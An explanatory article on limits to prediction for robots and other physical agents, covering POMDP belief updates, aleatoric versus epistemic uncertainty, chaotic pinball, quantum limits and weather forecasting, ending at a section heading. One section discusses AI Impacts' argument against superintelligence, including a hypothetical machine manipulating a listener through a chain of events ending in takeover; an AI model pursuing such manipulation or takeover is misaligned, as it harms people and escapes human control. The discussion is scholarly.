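# Uncertainty that no physical agent can remove: limits on prediction and control for robots and other embodied AI

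## What an agent inside the world can and cannot know

In robotics and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. Robots, self-driving cars and steerable balloons are physical agents, which are part of the world they act on. They learn about that world only through signals that arrive late, contain errors and cover a small part of what matters, and they usually have to act before they know everything relevant. Engineers can reduce much of the resulting uncertainty with better sensors, more data or faster computers. Working out how much remains, and why, involves physics, statistics, control engineering and computer science.

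Physical agents are usually compared with an imaginary agent that has none of these limits. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, described an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant. If it could also analyse all these data, nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would know the future as well as the past. Later writers called this intellect Laplace's demon. Laplace thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from it, and he described it in a book about probability, which reasoners need when they lack the demon's knowledge or ability to analyse it.

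A physical agent lacks four things that the demon has. Its data are incomplete; a camera in a corridor, for example, covers only one side of each wall. Its data are also inexact, and in some systems a tiny measurement error grows exponentially until the forecast is useless. Its computing power is limited, so it may not finish a forecast until after the event. Finally, it is part of the world it is trying to predict, so its predictions would have to cover its own body and its own next move. Mathematicians have proved that no device in that position can know everything.

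### A robot in an office building

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, begin with a robot that has a map and travels between the hallway intersections of a large office building. The robot sometimes stays put or goes too far when it tries to move, and sometimes overshoots when it tries to turn. A corridor sometimes looks like a corner to it, and a T-junction like an L-junction.

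The state is everything about the world at a given moment that affects what happens next, including where the robot stands, which way it faces, which doors are open, and who is walking towards it. The robot has access to the state only through its observations, or sensor readings. These depend on the state but do not determine it, since two different junctions can produce the same image. Over its whole lifetime, a robot gets only a sequence of actions and observations, as *Generalized Object Search* (2023) points out. From that sequence it can compute at most a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the possible states. The office robot might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance of the fifth. A best guess with a margin of error would describe this belief badly, because the average of the two likely floors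 lies between them, where the robot almost certainly is not.

The robot's last two parts are its world model and its controller. The world model predicts how the robot's actions will change the world. For example, it predicts that the command to go forward usually brings the robot to the next intersection but occasionally does not. The controller is the rule that turns observations or beliefs into actions. If the controller followed a route fixed in advance, the robot would carry out every command after an overshot turn in the wrong place. With feedback, the robot uses what it observes to correct its actions, so it can notice that it is at the wrong junction and turn back.

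### Working out a belief

Suppose the robot comes to a door that is equally likely to be open or closed. Its sensor reads "open" 90% of the time when the door is open, and 20% of the time when the door is closed. The sensor now reads "open".

The sensor can report "open" in two ways. Either the door is open and the sensor is right, with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, or the door is closed and the sensor is wrong, with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The belief that the door is open is the first probability divided by the sum of the two, 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.818, or about 82%. After a second "open" reading, the two products are 0.818 × 0.9 = 0.736 and 0.182 × 0.2 = 0.036, and the belief rises to 0.736 / 0.772 = 0.953, or about 95%. Each further "open" reading multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, so if the door never moves, enough of them bring the belief arbitrarily close to certainty.

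Now suppose the door has a 5% chance of switching between open and closed from one reading to the next. Before using each new reading, the robot has to account for this by changing its belief from p to q = 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p. It then uses the reading to update q to 0.9q / (0.9q + 0.2(1 − q)).

| "Open" readings in a row | Belief if the door stays put | Belief if the door may change |
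|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 94.3% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 97.6% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 99.99997% | 98.5% |

The right-hand column stops rising when the belief after a reading equals the belief before the last pause. This gives 0.63p² − 0.575p − 0.045 = 0, whose positive solution is p = 0.985. From then on, every pause lowers the belief from 98.5% to 93.7%, and every "open" reading brings it back to 98.5%.

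Old evidence loses value at the same rate when no new readings come in. The gap between the robot's belief and 50% shrinks by a tenth in each interval, so ten intervals after the last reading the robot is only 67% sure. The prediction horizon is how far ahead a forecast is still more accurate than a guess based on the long-run average, which here is 50%.

All of this assumes that the sensor's errors are independent. If the door is glass and causes the same sensor error each time, readings after the first add no information, so the belief should stay at 82% even if the door never moves.

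### The standard formal setting

Researchers usually write such problems as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In the definition by Kaelbling and colleagues it has six parts:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action;
- a reward function, which gives the expected immediate reward for every action in every state;
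- a set of observations;
- an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation for every action and the state it leads to.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the door example, the 5% is part of the transition function, and the 90% and 20% are part of the observation function.

The agent then splits into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which picks an action for each belief. With b for the old belief, a for the action, o for the observation, T for the transition function and O for the observation function, the new belief in a state s′ is

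b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum accounts for change, the factor in front of it weights the result by the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. A belief computed this way contains all the information from the agent's past that is relevant to the present state, so the agent can discard its old readings.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. The agent recognises the goal when it stands on it, but the other three squares look alike. A move east or west goes the wrong way one time in ten, and a move against an end wall leaves the agent where it is. At the start, the agent is equally likely to be on any of the three plain squares. After one move east without seeing the goal, it assigns a probability of 10% to the first square, 45% to the second and 45% to the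 fourth. A second such move raises the probability of the fourth square to about 74%. However often the agent repeats this, none of the three probabilities drops to zero, because any move can fail.

A POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most do some of both. The value of a belief depends on the rewards. Suppose driving into a closed door reduces the robot's reward by 50 units and a detour reduces it by 2. Driving on is then better only if the chance that the door is closed is below 4%. If the robot takes its last reading right at the changeable door, its belief that the door is open can reach 98.5%, which is high enough to drive on. If it takes that reading one interval earlier, its belief on arrival is at most 93.7%, so it should take the detour no matter how many readings it has collected.

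Kaelbling and colleagues' framework assumes a complete and correct model of how the world behaves, but a real robot does not come with one. The 98.5% is therefore only as accurate as the 5%, 90% and 20% used to calculate it. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey of applications, lists designing accurate models among the general challenges, along with the size of realistic sets of states, actions and observations.

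### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

A perfect sensor would remove the last 1.5% of uncertainty about whether the door is open now, but it would make the robot at most 95% sure that the door will be open one interval from now. A second camera behind the door might show whether someone is about to close it, which would remove part of the remaining 5%. A robot that has no such camera and must move at once cannot reduce that 5%.

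Uncertainty is reducible if more data, better sensors or more computing would remove it before the agent must act, and irreducible if nothing the agent can do would remove it by then. The literature mostly calls these two kinds epistemic and aleatoric, and often treats the difference as a fact about the world. The door example suggests that the difference depends on the agent, the question and the deadline.

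A coin toss, the stock example of aleatoric uncertainty, supports this reading, because someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the outcome better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are distinct only within a given model. *JUCAL* (2026), a work on calibrating classifiers, notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Radioactive decay is an exception, though few of a robot's problems resemble it. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) accept that a die roll is random only relative to a coarse model, but note that in standard quantum mechanics the moment of a decay is random by physical law, and no richer model makes it predictable.

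Structural engineers have long argued about how to separate aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatory if not, so the label reflects what someone intends to work on. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, by Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), draws a firmer line, in which aleatory uncertainty belongs to the structure and epistemic uncertainty to the observer. An example in the paper shows why engineers want this distinction. A structure fails when load exceeds strength. Its strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4, which gives a failure probability of about 0.27%. But nobody knows those averages exactly, and if the true average strength were 45, the same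 formula would give about 1%. More tests can settle which figure is right, but they don't reduce the variation from one structure to the next.

Machine-learning researchers have criticized the division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) collects definitions that contradict each other. Suppose a learner has worked out that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if it means the number of remaining models. Measurements have not separated the two kinds of uncertainty well either. The paper cites a comparison of many estimation methods in which the "aleatoric" and "epistemic" scores had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

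Kirchhof and colleagues also question how the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty applies to agents that can gather information. A chatbot's uncertainty about a vague question is irreducible if the conversation stops there, but reducible if the chatbot may ask what the user meant. Following Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, they describe the uncertainty as epistemic until the agent stops asking and aleatoric from then on. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise finds the boundary less clear for language-model agents that act step by step. The same problem arises for a robot that can walk round an obstacle and look. Kirchhof and colleagues would still keep both words, provided that writers say exactly what they mean by them.

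*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) makes a more constructive proposal. It starts from a decision and the loss each mistake would bring, and measures uncertainty as the loss an agent expects when it acts as well as its beliefs allow. The reducible part is the amount by which more data would lower that expected loss. This amount depends on the loss, the method of learning and the policy for gathering data, so changing any of them can change how much uncertainty counts as reducible. Because no one has infinite data, the paper recommends estimating the gain from a finite number of new observations, a limit that is in effect a deadline. For the door, if every wrong guess counts the same, a single reading cuts the expected error from 50% to 15%.

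*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) argues that more data does not always reduce uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. Its example has two places and a hidden fair coin. At place 0, where all the training data come from, every outcome is a fresh coin flip unrelated to the hidden one. At place 1, the outcome equals the hidden coin. A billion observations from place 0 leave the prediction for place 1 at fifty-fifty, but one observation from place 1 settles it. This uncertainty comes only from lack of knowledge, so the standard mathematical measure classes all of it as epistemic, yet more data from place 0 cannot reduce it. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds: aleatoric, reducible by more of the same data, and reducible only by data from a different source.

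The construction is artificial, but Young also treats the case in which the informative place appears in the ordinary data, but rarely. The uncertainty then falls, and the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the share of observations that come from that place. If one observation in a million is informative, learning much takes on the order of a million observations. For a machine that rarely meets dangerous situations, this case matters more than the one in which the informative place never appears. Designers also cannot rely on the machine to detect what it has not learned. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree, but Young proves that under some forms of training the disagreement shrinks to zero while the true uncertainty does not change.

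None of these critics denies that effort can reduce some uncertainties but not others. They object to treating this as a property of the uncertainty alone, and a definition that specifies an agent, a question and a deadline avoids most of that objection.

### Signals that have not arrived

Whatever sensors an agent has, it cannot detect an event before light from the event has had time to reach it, because no signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to arrive from the Moon and between about 3 and 22 minutes from Mars, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. An operator on Earth who sees a Mars rover rolling towards a ledge sees where the rover was minutes ago, and a command to stop takes just as long to reach it. The operator can often predict the rover's current position well from older data, but cannot check the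 prediction until newer data arrives.

The limit would also apply to Laplace's demon if it were inside the world. What happens at a given place one second from now can depend on anything now within 300,000 kilometres, the distance light travels in a second. An agent at that place has not yet received any light showing the current state of those surroundings. Even with perfect sensors, unlimited computing power and deterministic laws, it would lack some of the facts that determine what happens to it in the next second. The demon has those facts only because Laplace assumed it knows the state of the whole world at a single instant, which no agent inside the world can know.

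The speed of light limits most robots only in principle. Light crosses a ten-metre room in about 33 billionths of a second, and the camera and computer add far longer delays.

### Two claims to keep apart

Limits on data, precision, computing and signal speed each give good reason to believe that a physical agent will always face some uncertainty. Because this is true of every machine that anyone will build, we can learn little from it about any particular machine.

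It is a different claim to say that a particular uncertainty cannot be removed, and each case needs its own argument. Anyone making this claim has to specify the agent, the question and the deadline, then show that no observation or computation available to that agent in that time would help. In the door example, the argument succeeds for a robot that has one sensor and must move now, but fails if the same robot has a camera on the other side. Nine cases, from a pinball to a robotaxi near a school, test both claims.

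## Predicting a pinball: how errors too small to see grow

In pinball, a player uses two flippers to keep a steel ball moving on a sloping board full of obstacles. Physicists know the laws that govern the ball, and a computer can apply them faster than the ball moves, so the ball is hard to predict almost entirely because the data about it are inexact. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) calculated how fast a small error in the ball's position grows. He used the result to argue that some limits on prediction apply to any intelligence.

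Heninger simplifies pinball to three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, at the corners of an equilateral triangle with gaps of 5 cm between them. The board is flat and frictionless, so the ball keeps a constant speed and turns only when it hits a disk. The player tries to launch the ball so that it bounces between the disks for as long as possible.

### How a bounce magnifies an error

Suppose the ball heads for a disk of radius R along a line that passes a distance b from the disk's centre. It hits the disk at an angle θ from the head-on point, where b = R sin θ. The ball leaves the surface at the angle at which it arrived, so its new path makes an angle of 2θ with its old one.

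Now suppose the ball's true path is parallel to the planned one but a tiny distance db₀ to the side. The ball hits the disk at a slightly different angle, θ + dθ, where db₀ = R cos θ dθ. Its path after the bounce then differs in direction from the planned path by 2dθ. The next disk is at least a distance L away, and over that distance the two paths separate by at least 2L dθ. The error at the second disk is therefore

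db₁ ≥ 2L dθ = (2L/R) × db₀/cos θ ≥ (2L/R) × db₀.

The last step holds because cos θ is never more than 1. A glancing hit has a smaller cos θ and magnifies the error more. With L = 5 cm and R = 2 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2 × 5/2 = 5. The error grows because the disk is curved; two parallel paths would still be parallel after bouncing off a flat wall.

After N bounces the error has grown by a factor of at least 5ᴺ. An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ m wide, and 5¹² is about 244 million, so an error of one atom's width reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if the planned path hits the next disk in the centre, the true path may miss it.

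The factor of 5 leaves out the gap between the two paths before the bounce. Including it gives a factor of 1 + 2L/R = 6, and an error the width of an atom then grows larger than the disk after 11 bounces. Heninger also treats the ball as a point, which overstates the growth. A real pinball is about 2.7 cm across, so its centre moves like a point bouncing between disks of radius 3.35 cm that are only 2.3 cm apart, and errors in its path grow two- to threefold at each head-on bounce. The figure of 12 bounces is specific to Heninger's simplified game, but in either version errors grow by at least a constant factor at each bounce.

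### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Physicists call this kind of growth chaos. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (2023), a study of three bodies moving under gravity, defines a system's response as chaotic if any small disturbance grows exponentially, and regular if it grows more slowly.

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast errors grow. It is the average natural logarithm of the growth factor per step, so an initial error d₀ becomes about d₀ × e^(λN) after N steps. In Heninger's game, λ is at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. A ball moving at 1 m/s crosses a gap in 0.05 seconds, so λ is about 32 per second. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Here it is about 0.03 seconds.

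If D is the largest error that still leaves a forecast useful, the prediction horizon is

N = ln(D/d₀)/λ.

Because the initial error appears only inside the logarithm, measuring the ball ten times more precisely extends the horizon by just ln 10/ln 5, or 1.4 bounces, and measuring it a million times more precisely adds fewer than nine. If the ball instead rolled on without hitting anything, halving the error in its direction would double the distance over which a forecast held. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) describe the chaotic case as giving only logarithmic returns to precision.

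A chaotic system can have a long or short prediction horizon in practice. The solar system's Lyapunov time is about 5 million years, so astronomers can still predict next year's eclipses. For weather, Selz and Craig report in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that tiny disturbances in conventional simulations affect even the largest planetary scales after about two weeks.

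### Is 12 bounces a limit in principle?

Heninger claims that no intelligence, however good its equipment, could predict the ball for more than 12 bounces. He bases this on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a law of quantum mechanics under which an object's position and momentum cannot both be exact. He takes this to mean that nobody can place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom.

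Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits a heavy ball much less than an electron. It says that the uncertainty in position times the uncertainty in momentum is at least ħ/2, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Confining an electron to an atom's width makes its speed uncertain by hundreds of kilometres per second. A standard pinball weighs about 80 g, so confining it just as tightly makes its speed uncertain by only 7 × 10⁻²⁴ m/s. By the time the ball reached the next disk, that uncertainty would have shifted its position by far less than the width of an atomic nucleus.

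Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, use a method that gives a better estimate. If the ball's sideways position is uncertain by a, its sideways speed is uncertain by at least ħ/(2ma), where m is its mass. While the ball crosses a gap L at speed v, this second uncertainty grows into an extra error in position, so the total on arrival is about

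a + ħL/(2mva).

Reducing a shrinks the first term but increases the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, at a = √(ħL/2mv). For an 80 g ball moving at 1 m/s across a 5 cm gap, a is 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ m and the total is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ m, about nine million times smaller than an atom. If each bounce multiplies this error by 5, it reaches 0.5 cm after 21 bounces and 2.7 cm after 22. With a growth factor of 6, it becomes larger than the disk after 20 bounces.

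Prediction therefore has a limit in principle, but in Heninger's game it is closer to 22 bounces than 12. The estimate is rough, and an experimenter who divided the uncertainty between position and speed more cleverly could predict more bounces, though not an unlimited number. As Heninger explains in an appendix, quantum mechanics describes the ball as a small packet of waves, whose centre follows the ordinary path and whose width grows at the rate the Lyapunov exponent gives. Once the packet has spread across the machine, even a perfect calculation gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place.

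Much larger disturbances make a real forecast fail well before that point. At room temperature, an 80 g ball has a random drift of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s, which moves it by roughly a tenth of an atom's width between disks. An experimenter could measure this drift or cool the ball, but air molecules and the vibrating atoms of the disks would keep adding new disturbances. Surface roughness usually disturbs the ball more. A bump 10 nanometres high, or about a hundred atoms, is a small flaw even on polished metal. It also tilts the surface, which can deflect the ball more than the bump's height alone would.

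| Error at the start | Typical origin | Bounces until the error equals the disk's radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | a careful launch by hand | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | a precise machine | 6.2 |
| 10 nanometres | roughness of a polished surface (height only) | 9.0 |
| 0.1 nanometres | width of an atom | 11.9 |
| 0.01 nanometres | thermal drift of the whole ball | 13.2 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ m | quantum minimum | 21.8 |

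Between the first row and the last, precision improves nearly nine trillion times and the horizon grows by fewer than 19 bounces.

Some of these errors can be reduced. The bumps on a disk don't move, so someone could map them and include them in the forecast. Errors from thermal motion are harder to remove. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) argues that anyone who could measure and predict the motion of individual atoms could sort fast ones from slow ones, which would break the second law of thermodynamics, and even a superintelligence presumably has to obey that law. *Irreducible Detail*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, makes the weaker and safer claim that, because of thermodynamics, precise information about a system's state takes very large resources to obtain. Either way, the practical result for a pinball player is the same, because no one will devote those resources to predicting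 a fourteenth bounce.

### Collisions in air, water and billiards

Albrecht and Phillips applied their method to four systems, treating each as a gas of colliding balls. They calculated how many collisions it takes before quantum uncertainty alone makes it unclear which ball will be in the next collision.

| System | Radius of each body | Distance between collisions | Quantum uncertainty at the first collision | Collisions until it dominates |
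|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 0.16 nanometres | 340 nanometres | 2.9 nanometres | −0.3 |
| Water at body temperature | 0.30 nanometres | 0.54 nanometres | 0.13 nanometres | 0.6 |
| Billiards | 2.9 cm | 1 m | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ m | 8 |
| Bumper cars | 1 m | 2 m | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m | 25 |

A result below 1 means that the formula does not apply, because quantum uncertainty dominates from the start. In air, for example, a molecule's position is uncertain by about 18 times its radius before it hits anything. Billiard balls reach the limit much sooner than bumper cars because they travel farther between collisions, relative to their size. Each collision multiplies the error by 70 for the balls and by 5 for the cars.

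Albrecht and Phillips conclude that all the randomness people successfully describe with probabilities ultimately comes from quantum physics, and they extend the argument to a coin toss. The timing of human nerve signals varies by about a thousandth of a second, which other researchers have traced to the random motion of molecules in the watery fluid around nerve cells. For a coin tossed at 5 m/s, Albrecht and Phillips calculate that this variation changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, enough to decide between heads and tails. They call this a plausibility argument and admit that it neglects significant factors. If they are right, nobody could predict the toss before the hand moves, but someone with a fast camera could still predict it once the coin is in the air.

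Three bodies that attract each other by gravity can be even more sensitive. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen, 2020) reports simulations of 1,212 such systems, each starting with three equal masses at rest. Each simulation ran forwards until one body escaped and left the other two orbiting each other, and then ran backwards. Newton's equations work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so an accurate simulation should return to its starting position. If rounding errors have grown too large, it will end up somewhere else.

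At close to the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, about half of the systems failed the test. When the researchers increased the precision far beyond that, the share of failures fell slowly, roughly halving with every ten extra decimal digits. They then considered three black holes, each a million times as massive as the Sun, that start about three light years apart with no overall rotation. From the trend, they estimated that up to 5% of such systems would be sensitive to changes smaller than the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m, a scale at which physicists expect current theories of space and gravity to fail. In Heninger's game, an error of one Planck length would outgrow a disk after 48 bounces.

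The 5% applies only to systems with no overall rotation, and a different set of starting positions could give a different share. Some starting positions are also not sensitive to tiny changes. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) simulated 102,400 three-body systems whose starting positions differed from their neighbours' by about 1/320 of a Planck length. Even at this scale, there were regular regions, where a tiny change makes no difference to the outcome, among the chaotic ones. Anyone who calls a particular three-body system unpredictable therefore has to show that it starts in a chaotic region.

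Boekholt and colleagues also found that the overall statistics were much more robust than the individual paths. They compared how long the systems lasted in their least and most precise simulations. Individual systems often had very different lifetimes in the two, but a standard statistical test did not detect a difference between the two sets of lifetimes. Forecasters can therefore estimate how often such systems break up early, even if they can't predict when a particular system will break up.

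### What chaos implies for a superintelligence

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to question the common assumption that a superintelligence would far outperform humans at nearly everything. They define a superintelligence as a system with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that is still bound by the laws of physics. They argue that skill often depends on prediction, and that some predictions are impossible for any intelligence. Where a skill depends on such predictions, extra intelligence helps much less.

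AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares how well humans and machines can play three games. People can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine can beat them at it. In chess, the best machines have been stronger than the best humans since 1997. In pinball, according to AI Impacts, neither humans nor machines can plan a shot that bounces more than a few times before it returns to the flippers.

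The argument is strongest against plans that depend on a long chain of events. AI Impacts describes a story where a machine says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice, setting off a sequence of events that no human could follow and that ends with the machine taking over. At some point such a chain would pass through a chaotic system whose outcome the machine could not have calculated. AI Impacts concedes that few people's views on AI risk depend on this story.

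Chaos may also limit how well machines can predict human behaviour. AI Impacts estimates that chaos in nerve cells typically has a Lyapunov time of less than a second, so even a perfect copy of a brain might soon behave differently from the original. If so, a machine could not choose its words by testing them on a simulated copy of the listener. Experiments have found chaos in single nerve cells and small networks, but researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal activity in the whole brain show it. AI Impacts acknowledges that activity at some intermediate scale may average out small disturbances before they affect behaviour, and that people are often predictable.

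Critics on the forum LessWrong mostly accept the pinball calculation but reject what Heninger and Johnson infer from it. Some object that the same argument applies to humans, who manage well in a chaotic world. One reader of the essay, posted there under the heading *The Power of Intelligence*, pointed out that people prepare for whatever weather comes as well as forecasting it. Another noted that humans have travelled to the Moon and survived in Antarctica without being omniscient, and that an AI could be far more capable than humans without omniscience too. To win a pinball competition, a machine only has to play better than the other competitors, and it would never get tired or distracted.

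Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They have to predict only that short trip, and each catch removes the errors that have built up. A reply to the forum version of *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that this technique undermines Heninger's conclusion about skill, because he never shows that a player's score has a ceiling. It would make no difference to these players whether the prediction horizon was 13 bounces or 120. The reply also describes a choice between one action that leads into complete chaos and another that brings the highest possible reward. The best strategy is always to take the second, and an agent can learn this without predicting anything about the chaos.

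An agent can also suppress chaos that it cannot avoid. Suppose a camera located Heninger's ball to within 0.1 mm after every bounce, and a magnet pushed the ball back towards its planned path. If each correction arrived in time, the error would reach about half a millimetre at the next disk and then shrink again. The ball could keep bouncing indefinitely, although nobody could have predicted its uncorrected path for more than four bounces. The same LessWrong critic notes that fast corrections, accurate predictions and strong pushes can partly replace one another. Chaos can even reduce the force needed for control, because a push that moves the ball by an atom's width changes its position by centimetres 12 bounces later.

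Supporters of the chaos argument can answer that control has its own requirements. AI Impacts points out that a controller must act faster than the Lyapunov time, with signals of the same kind as the disturbances it has to cancel. If atomic-scale noise in a brain does grow until it affects behaviour, complete control of that brain would require sending precise signals deep into it more than once a second. A commenter on *The Power of Intelligence* adds that a chaotic system drifts off course as soon as the controller loses contact with it. Other agents can also steer the system in the opposite direction, and they can deliberately make themselves hard to predict by basing their choices on good random numbers.

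These replies leave Heninger and Johnson with a narrower conclusion. If a long chain of events passes through chaos, an agent cannot start it, leave it alone and rely on a precise result. The agent has to stay involved and keep correcting, or choose a plan that works however the chaotic part turns out. This restricts secret or remote plans and weakens stories in which one well-chosen remark decides the future, but it does not show that a superintelligence would be only slightly more capable than people. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that humans helped by specialised AI could compete with a superintelligence, but AI Impacts itself judges this unlikely, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

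The two sides still disagree about how many important tasks force an agent through chaos with no chance to correct its course, a question that can't be settled by the pinball calculation. Engineers can often tell whether a particular design has this problem. *Applications of Chaos* (2024) reports a conversation with Hastings Greer, a trebuchet enthusiast. Trebuchets are medieval catapults that hobbyists now build to throw pumpkins, and some designs swing like a double pendulum, a standard example of a chaotic system. According to Greer, a trebuchet that can be aimed only by solving the double pendulum will not win competitions.

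## Forecasting the weather and steering balloons through it

The atmosphere is chaotic, like a game of pinball, but its motions range from gusts a few metres across to waves thousands of kilometres long. Small motions become unpredictable much sooner than large ones, and their errors then spread to the large ones. Better measurements may therefore eventually stop extending the forecast, whereas in pinball they always extend it a little. Since the 1960s, most meteorologists have put the resulting limit at about two weeks, but experiments with a learned weather model have recently reopened the question.

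A forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the present state of the whole atmosphere that combines recent observations with an earlier forecast. A weather model then calculates how that state will change. Conventional models solve the equations of physics on a grid of points, while learned models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) report in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* that, once trained, learned models run up to 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional ones.

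### Where the two weeks come from

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the estimated limit on weather forecasting to Jule Charney and co-authors, who reported in 1966 that errors in an early computer model of the global atmosphere doubled every five days. Extrapolating from that rate suggested a limit of about two weeks.

Exponential error growth alone doesn't set a fixed limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. In modern models, errors of today's size double in about a day. At that rate, an analysis ten times as accurate would extend a forecast by log₂10 ≈ 3.3 days, and each further tenfold improvement would add another 3.3 days.

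In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to argue that errors in small eddies spread to larger ones so quickly that even the largest become unpredictable within about two weeks.

A simple sum shows how this can happen. Suppose that eddies 8,000 km across become unpredictable five days after eddies half their size do. In a standard theory of turbulence, the time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to its size to the power 2/3. Each halving of size therefore shortens the delay by a factor of 2^(−2/3) = 0.63. If observers measure every eddy down to some size and miss everything smaller, the horizon for the largest eddies is the sum of the delays from that size upwards. With no lower limit on size, it is

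5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … = 5/(1 − 0.63) = 13.5 days.

| Smallest eddies measured | Days until the largest eddies are unpredictable |
|---|---|
| 8,000 km | 5.0 |
| 4,000 km | 8.1 |
| 2,000 km | 10.1 |
| 1,000 km | 11.4 |
| 500 km | 12.2 |
| 16 km | 13.4 |
| 15 m | 13.5 |

Going from 16 km to 15 m means measuring eddies a thousand times smaller, and it extends the forecast by about three hours.

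The five days in this example are arbitrary, and the 2/3 rule fits real winds only at scales below about 400 km. In larger motions, each halving of size takes roughly the same time, but the sum is still finite because only a few halvings separate the largest weather patterns from 400 km. Lorenz's model was also too simple to give a reliable number. Vonich and Hakim note that it left out friction-like energy losses and the temperature contrasts that drive large storms, a weakness Lorenz later acknowledged.

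More complete models give similar limits. In 2019, Zhang and co-authors estimated that reducing today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Other simulations, with grids fine enough to represent thunderstorms, gave a limit of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

Selz and Craig summarise how errors spread in these simulations in three stages. First, a tiny disturbance grows inside rain clouds until, within 6 to 12 hours, the pattern of clouds is completely different. Air flowing out of the storms and waves set off by them then carry the differences outwards. Finally, the differences grow within the large weather systems until no part of the forecast is reliable.

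### Practical and intrinsic limits

The practical limit is how far ahead forecasters can predict the weather with current models and current errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere. The intrinsic limit is how far ahead they could predict it if those errors were almost zero. Forecasters can extend the practical limit by improving the models and reducing the errors, but only as far as the intrinsic limit.

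Selz and Craig studied both in ICON, a conventional model developed by the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. They ran groups of five simulations with slightly different starting states. Across the groups, the size of these differences ranged from 0.1% to 100% of the uncertainty in today's analyses. They defined the horizon as the time until the variance between the simulated winds reached a quarter of its eventual maximum.

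The forecast horizon grew steadily as initial uncertainty fell to about 10% of today's level, as it does in pinball. Below that, smaller errors grew faster, which cancelled more and more of the benefit of reducing them, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The error threshold of a quarter is arbitrary, and a user who tolerated larger errors would get a longer horizon.

All the simulations began on one date in June 2021. The best version of ICON, with a grid spacing of 2.5 km, needed too much computing time to run for more than a few days, so the estimate of 12 to 13 days comes from coarser versions, which have to approximate thunderstorms. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), an earlier study by Selz and Craig, reports that five three-day simulations at 2.5 km spacing took 1.3 million hours of processor time.

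If ICON is right, better satellites and models would remove much of the uncertainty about next week's weather. But the uncertainty about the weather on a particular afternoon a month from now is irreducible for any forecaster whose measurements contain even a tiny error.

### Finding a better starting state with hindsight

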